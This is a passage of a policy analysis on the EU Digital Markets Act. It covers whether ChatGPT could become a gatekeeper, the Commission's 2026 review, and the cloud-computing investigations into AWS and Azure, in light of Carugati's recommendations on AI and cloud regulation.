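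That decision doesn't bind the Commission under the Digital Markets Act, but the two laws define a search engine in almost the same words. It would be awkward for the Commission to call ChatGPT a search engine under one and not the other. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, think gatekeeper status "no longer looks far-fetched", although the test for it is more demanding.

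ChatGPT easily passes the threshold for end users. It probably passes the one for business users too, since every business with a website in its index counts as one. If ChatGPT relies partly on other companies' indexes, OpenAI might dispute that count.

The three-year requirement is the main obstacle. ChatGPT search had well under 45 million users in 2024 and well over that in 2025. If OpenAI's financial year is the calendar year and its user numbers stay above the thresholds, it will have met them for three consecutive years at the end of 2027. After notification, designation and the compliance period, its duties would start in late 2028.

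The Commission could instead open a market investigation now and try to show that OpenAI meets the criteria without the three-year record. If the Commission met its 12-month target, the duties would start around June 2028. That is only about five months sooner, and the Commission would have to prove its case without a presumption.

Advertising could strengthen that case. According to Vermeulen and Lemoine, OpenAI announced shortly before the August decision that it would let advertisers place ads in ChatGPT across Europe. If advertisers come to rely on ChatGPT, that would be further evidence that businesses need it to reach customers. If ChatGPT is a search engine, its advertising business would also be a core platform service.

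*Regulating artificial intelligence*, an analysis by the law firm Hausfeld, suggests that the Act's definition of a virtual assistant could cover ChatGPT or Claude. Both answer questions and carry out tasks, so the argument would be about how far they provide access to other services. The more people use ChatGPT to make bookings, buy things or operate other apps, the better it fits the definition.

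The user count is a bigger problem for a virtual assistant than for a search engine. The Act's annex counts developers as business users only if they offer an application for the assistant or make an existing one accessible through it. A restaurant that ChatGPT recommends doesn't count, even if half its customers come that way. To trigger the presumption, ChatGPT would need 10,000 such developers in the EU in each of three years. No firm has notified the Commission of a virtual assistant that meets the thresholds. This helps explain why some stakeholders Carugati describes want to change how the Act counts users, particularly for virtual assistants. Without such a change, the Commission would probably need a market investigation.

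If legislators created a new category for generative AI, they could write a definition that clearly included ChatGPT, and count every business that depends on it. They could also cover the many conversations in which ChatGPT doesn't search the web. But an amendment would probably not impose its first duties until around 2030, and by then ChatGPT could have been a designated search engine for more than a year. A new category would give OpenAI duties that suit a chatbot better, such as giving developers access, and leave less argument about which parts of ChatGPT the Act covers. The category would matter more for an AI service that neither searches the web nor gives access to other services, such as a model that a firm sells only to developers.

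The existing categories therefore offer a faster way to regulate the largest chatbot than adding a new category, which Carugati opposes. This reduces the downside of following his advice, but it also means that the Act could still cover standalone chatbots without a new category.

### What the Commission decided in 2026

In its April 2026 review, the Commission came to a similar conclusion about new legislation and left the list of services and the designation criteria unchanged. Some respondents had asked for a period shorter than three years because AI services grow quickly, but the Commission thought it could deal with such cases through market investigations. It has never used the lighter duties for emerging gatekeepers, though it says it considers them when it looks for possible candidates.

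Its reasons differed from Carugati's. It mostly argued that the Act was too new to revise after two years of enforcement and that existing tools could deal with many of the problems. It also said that AI's potential "justifies special vigilance" and noted that AI resembles markets the Act already regulates. It did not find that AI markets were competitive enough to leave alone. In a resolution, the European Parliament (2026) also expressed concern that generative AI and AI-driven virtual assistants were reshaping market structures and users' access to services.

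The Commission will assess whether to designate some AI services as virtual assistants, and whether it needs a formal market investigation into adding AI to the Act's list of categories or updating the Act's duties. It plans to use what it learns from its current cases. It has set no deadline for either assessment, but the next full review is due in 2029.

The Commission has already started collecting evidence on AI assistants. Crofts (2026) reports in *AI assistants face EU review for possible ‘gatekeeper’ designation* that by June 2026 large technology companies were telling the Commission how many people used their assistants. The article names Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among the firms that run them. Designating Google's Gemini might change more for users than designating ChatGPT, because Google would then have to show Android users a screen for choosing their default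 assistant.

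## Cloud computing and cloud access to AI models

Most AI developers rent the computers they use to train and run their models, and many also sell their models through the same cloud companies. The Act already lists cloud computing among the services it covers, so the Commission can regulate a cloud provider without an amendment if it decides that the provider is a gatekeeper.

The Act's user thresholds make that harder, because they suit consumer services much better than cloud computing. For cloud, the annex counts only end users who use the provider's services in return for some kind of payment. Suppose a bank with five million customers runs its app on Amazon Web Services (AWS). If AWS fails, the app stops working for all five million, but they probably don't count as AWS users because they have no dealings with it. AWS and Microsoft's Azure are the two largest cloud services in the EU,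 and both miss the thresholds, so the Commission can't rely on a presumption and must prove that they meet the Act's three criteria.

### How AI developers and cloud providers depend on each other

Carugati's *The competitive relationship between cloud computing and generative AI* (2023) described how cloud providers and AI developers need each other. Developers need an enormous amount of computing power for the weeks it takes to train a model, and afterwards their needs vary with the number of people using it. Renting saves them from buying expensive hardware that they can't easily scale up or down. Cloud providers want developers as customers and want their models, which help to sell office software, search engines and other products.

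Cloud providers and AI developers work together at three levels. The providers rent out infrastructure such as servers and chips, offer platforms with tools for building applications, and sell finished software. In 2023 Microsoft worked with OpenAI at all three. It built a supercomputer to train OpenAI's models, sold access to them through Azure, and put them into Windows and its office software.

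Microsoft had invested more than $11 billion in OpenAI since 2019, and OpenAI's technology was available only through Azure. Other partnerships were not exclusive. Anthropic, for example, had agreements with both AWS and Google in 2023. Carugati worried more about exclusive deals, because they make it hard for the developer and its customers to move to another cloud. OpenAI has since found other suppliers, and in November 2025 it agreed to buy $38 billion of computing from AWS. So a leading developer can loosen an exclusive deal, though a small developer would have much less bargaining power.

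Carugati identified several ways these relationships could harm competition. Nvidia, which had an estimated 88 per cent of the market for AI chips in 2022, might favour the largest cloud providers during a shortage. Developers who went to those providers for chips might stay after the shortage ended. A cloud provider might also make it hard for customers to leave, promote its own models over those of other developers, or use its customers' data to build competing products. He doubted that providers would misuse data this way, since they would lose their customers' trust. He also thought that bundling a cloud service with an AI model would do little harm as long as no AI developer was dominant.

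His most detailed example was about tying. He had already worried that the owner of a dominant operating system or office suite could make developers use a particular AI model. If that model is available only on the owner's cloud, the clouds that host rival models would lose developers too. Designating Azure would partly prevent this by closing the gap in the Act's tying ban, so that Microsoft could not require people to sign up for Azure to use Windows. It wouldn't help if the dominant product were office software, which the Act doesn't cover.

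### What merger control and antitrust can do

Carugati thought in 2023 that existing law could address some of these risks. Merger control lets the Commission review a deal before it takes effect, but only if one firm gains lasting control over another, and many partnerships may not give a firm that much control. In November 2023 the German competition authority found that Microsoft had a "material competitive influence" over OpenAI. Gaining such influence counts as a merger under German law, but the deal fell below the German threshold for review.

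He suggested that the EU adopt a similar test, but then doubted that it would be worth the effort, because the Commission would have to review many harmless deals across the economy to catch a few harmful partnerships. For now, he advised it to use antitrust law and existing regulations, and to act quickly through interim measures because competition risks would "likely materialise imminently". This advice is more urgent than any he gave on AI or cloud in 2025. The Commission's 2026 order on WhatsApp shows that interim measures can work quickly in an AI case.

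Carugati thought that an abuse of dominance in the cloud market itself was unlikely, because no provider appeared to have a dominant position. He cited the French competition authority's estimates of revenue from cloud infrastructure and platforms in France in 2021:

| Provider | Share of revenue, France, 2021 |
|---|---|
| AWS | 47% |
| Microsoft | 17% |
| Google | 8% |
| Others | 29% |

These figures don't support him very well. EU courts normally presume that a firm with half the market is dominant, and they have found dominance at lower shares. But Carugati warned that cloud markets are hard to define and measure, and the estimates are for one country five years ago. The order at the top has not changed. In June 2026 the Commission described AWS as the largest cloud service in the EU and Azure as the second largest, but it did not publish their shares. Worldwide, AWS is the largest, followed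 by Azure and Google Cloud, according to Reuters' *EU probes Amazon, Microsoft's cloud services for potential curbs* (2025).

### Barriers to switching and the Data Act

By September 2025, Carugati relied heavily on the EU's Data Act, which gives customers rights when they switch between cloud providers and applies to nearly all providers, large and small. He recommended that the Commission first assess whether the Data Act and competition law are better suited than the DMA to dealing with egress fees, cloud credits and software licensing.

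Amazon, one of Carugati's clients, made a similar argument in June 2026. It said that the Data Act already regulates cloud services comprehensively and that the DMA would add an overlapping layer, according to Foo in *EU targets Amazon, Microsoft cloud units for Big Tech "gatekeeper" rules*. But Carugati took the point from the French competition authority, which concluded in 2023 that the Data Act might be the better way to address many of the concerns about cloud. The strength of the argument depends on which cloud practice is at issue.

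*Egress fees* are charges for moving data out of a cloud. At an illustrative price of five cents per gigabyte, a company that keeps 400 terabytes of medical scans on AWS would pay $20,000 to move them to another provider to train an AI model. That is probably less than it would spend on staff time for the move, but the fee recurs if the company stores data in one cloud and regularly trains models in another. From 12 January 2027, the Data Act bans charges for switching providers, and until then it limits them to the provider's costs. A provider may still pass on its costs when a customer uses two clouds at once. The Data Act therefore largely solves the problem for companies that switch, and reduces it for those that want to use both clouds. The DMA might go further, because it requires gatekeepers to give business users free and continuous access to the data they generate on a service.

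*Limits on interoperability* are more serious. If the company has built its software around AWS's own databases and AI tools, it would have to rewrite much of that software to move. For basic infrastructure, the Data Act requires the old provider to help the customer reach "functional equivalence", a minimum level of the same functions, with the new provider. Providers of platforms and software must offer open interfaces free of charge. Carugati wrote in 2023 that it was unclear whether these duties would cover generative AI services, and the French authority had found a draft of the law similarly vague. He wanted the Commission to specify the requirements, but only for basic functions, because he feared that uniform standards would discourage innovation. His 2025 recommendation on cloud doesn't address these doubts.

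The DMA isn't an obvious improvement for cloud computing. Its main interoperability duty covers operating systems and virtual assistants, not cloud services, and Carugati noted in 2023 that the Act doesn't address interoperability between clouds.

*Cloud credits* are free or discounted computing, which providers often give to start-ups. An AI start-up may choose a provider for its credits, build its product with that provider's tools, and find it expensive to leave when the credits run out. The Data Act makes leaving cheaper but doesn't restrict the credits. It also doesn't count early termination penalties as switching charges, so a customer that has committed to a minimum spend may still have to pay to leave. Competition law can stop a dominant firm from using discounts to exclude rivals, but this requires proof of dominance and likely effects. The DMA has no specific duty on credits. Banning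 them could easily hurt young AI companies, many of which couldn't otherwise afford the computing.

*Software licensing* becomes a problem when a firm charges more for its software, or restricts its use, on other companies' clouds. If the medical company depends on a Microsoft database, such terms could make Azure the cheapest place to run it, and the company might then use Azure's AI tools because its data is there. The Data Act doesn't regulate these prices. Competition law fits better because the firm's power comes from its software, not its cloud. If Azure were designated under the DMA, the ban on tying would apply to Microsoft requiring customers to use Azure, but probably not to Microsoft only making the alternatives more expensive.

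Carugati's advice works best for egress fees, where the Data Act has a clear rule, and for licensing, where competition law addresses the source of the problem. It works less well for interoperability and credits, but designation under the DMA's current duties wouldn't do much about those either.

His timing is harder to defend. The Data Act began to apply on 12 September 2025, two days after he sent his submission, and its ban on switching charges doesn't start until January 2027. An assessment of how well it works could take until 2028, and he doesn't suggest what the Commission should do about cloud providers in the meantime. He also calls cloud and generative AI "dynamic and nascent markets", which is reasonable for generative AI in 2025 but less so for cloud, since AWS launched in 2006.

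### Model-as-a-service

Cloud providers also sell access to their own and other developers' AI models. Customers send requests to a model and pay for what they use, without running it themselves. In 2023 Amazon's service, Bedrock, offered models from Anthropic, Cohere, Meta, Stability AI, AI21 Labs and Amazon itself. This "model-as-a-service" business could make a cloud provider a gateway between AI developers and the companies that use their models.

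In June 2024 the French competition authority recommended that the Commission closely watch cloud services that offer access to AI models, and assess whether any provider should be designated a gatekeeper. Carugati replied in 2025 that the market for these services was young and competitive, and that the cloud was only one way to reach a model. Companies can choose among several cloud providers, go directly to a model's developer, or download an open model from a site such as Hugging Face.

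This answer works for the medical company if it only needs to summarise short reports. If AWS doesn't offer the model it wants, the company can send the reports directly to the model's developer. A million requests of ten kilobytes each come to ten gigabytes, which would cost 50 cents to move at the same illustrative price. The company would need a new contract and a security review, and would have to make sure it could lawfully send patient data to another firm. These are real obstacles, but many companies could overcome them.

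If the company wants to adapt a model using its whole archive of scans, its choices are worse. It could copy 400 terabytes to another provider and keep both copies secure and up to date. Or it could download an open model and run it on AWS, but it would still be renting computers from the same provider. Carugati's alternatives are good evidence that companies can choose among models, but not that they can easily switch clouds once their data is in one.

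AI developers have a similar problem. If hospitals prefer to buy AI through the cloud provider that already holds their data, a developer whose model isn't available there may lose them as customers, even if it sells the model on its own website. To test Carugati's claim, the Commission would need to know how much of developers' business comes through each cloud provider, and whether customers go elsewhere when a provider drops a model or raises its price.

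If the Commission designates AWS or Azure, it may not have to treat model-as-a-service separately. Carugati accepts that designating a service also covers the generative AI features embedded in it. The same reasoning could cover Bedrock, Amazon's model-as-a-service offering, because it is part of AWS, though this depends on how the Commission defines the designated service. The Act would then ban Amazon from using business users' non-public data to compete with them, which would matter to AI developers whose models Amazon sells alongside its own.

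### The Commission's cloud investigations

On 18 November 2025 the Commission opened two market investigations into whether Amazon and Microsoft should be gatekeepers for cloud computing. It opened a third into whether the Act's current duties can deal with unfair practices and weak competition in the cloud sector. The Dutch competition authority is helping with all three.

On 25 June 2026 the European Commission reached the preliminary view that it should designate both AWS and Azure. It gave its reasons in *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026). Both have led the market for many years, have very large customer bases and appear to benefit from high switching costs. Their capacity and investment also seem to have grown well beyond those of competitors. The Commission also found that AI tools and partnerships had become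 "a decisive factor in cloud procurement", and that AWS and Azure seemed to keep much of the extra demand from AI within their own services.

This last finding is the most relevant to Carugati's argument. In 2023 he thought AI could strengthen the largest cloud providers, but that the effect would depend on how much of their business came from AI. The Commission now seems to think the effect is large, but it has not published the figures behind this finding. Customers who choose a cloud for its AI models might also switch clouds to get better ones.

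Microsoft objected that the Commission was ignoring "the growing power of Google Cloud and Gemini", as Foo reports. If companies increasingly choose a cloud provider for its AI, Google could gain quickly, since it has its own leading models and AI chips. That could be a reason to investigate Google too, or evidence that the lead held by AWS and Azure may not last. But Google's growth would cast much doubt on the Commission's case only if Google were winning over its rivals' existing customers as well as new business.

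The Commission has missed its 12-month target for the two designation investigations. In October, Stan cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to decide in November. Pritchard (2026), in *EU Set to Name AWS and Azure Gatekeepers Under the DMA*, reports that it had not announced a decision as of 6 December, although two unnamed sources expected it to designate both services.

Cloud computing comes much closer than generative AI to meeting Carugati's standard of an entrenched position, so his case for waiting rests mainly on the claim that other laws may work better. The Act doesn't require the Commission to decide whether they would before it designates a firm, but the answer affects what designation would achieve. If the Commission designated AWS and Azure in December 2026, they would have to comply by June 2027. The Commission's report on whether the Act's duties suit cloud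 computing is due in May 2027, so they would be preparing to follow rules that might soon change.
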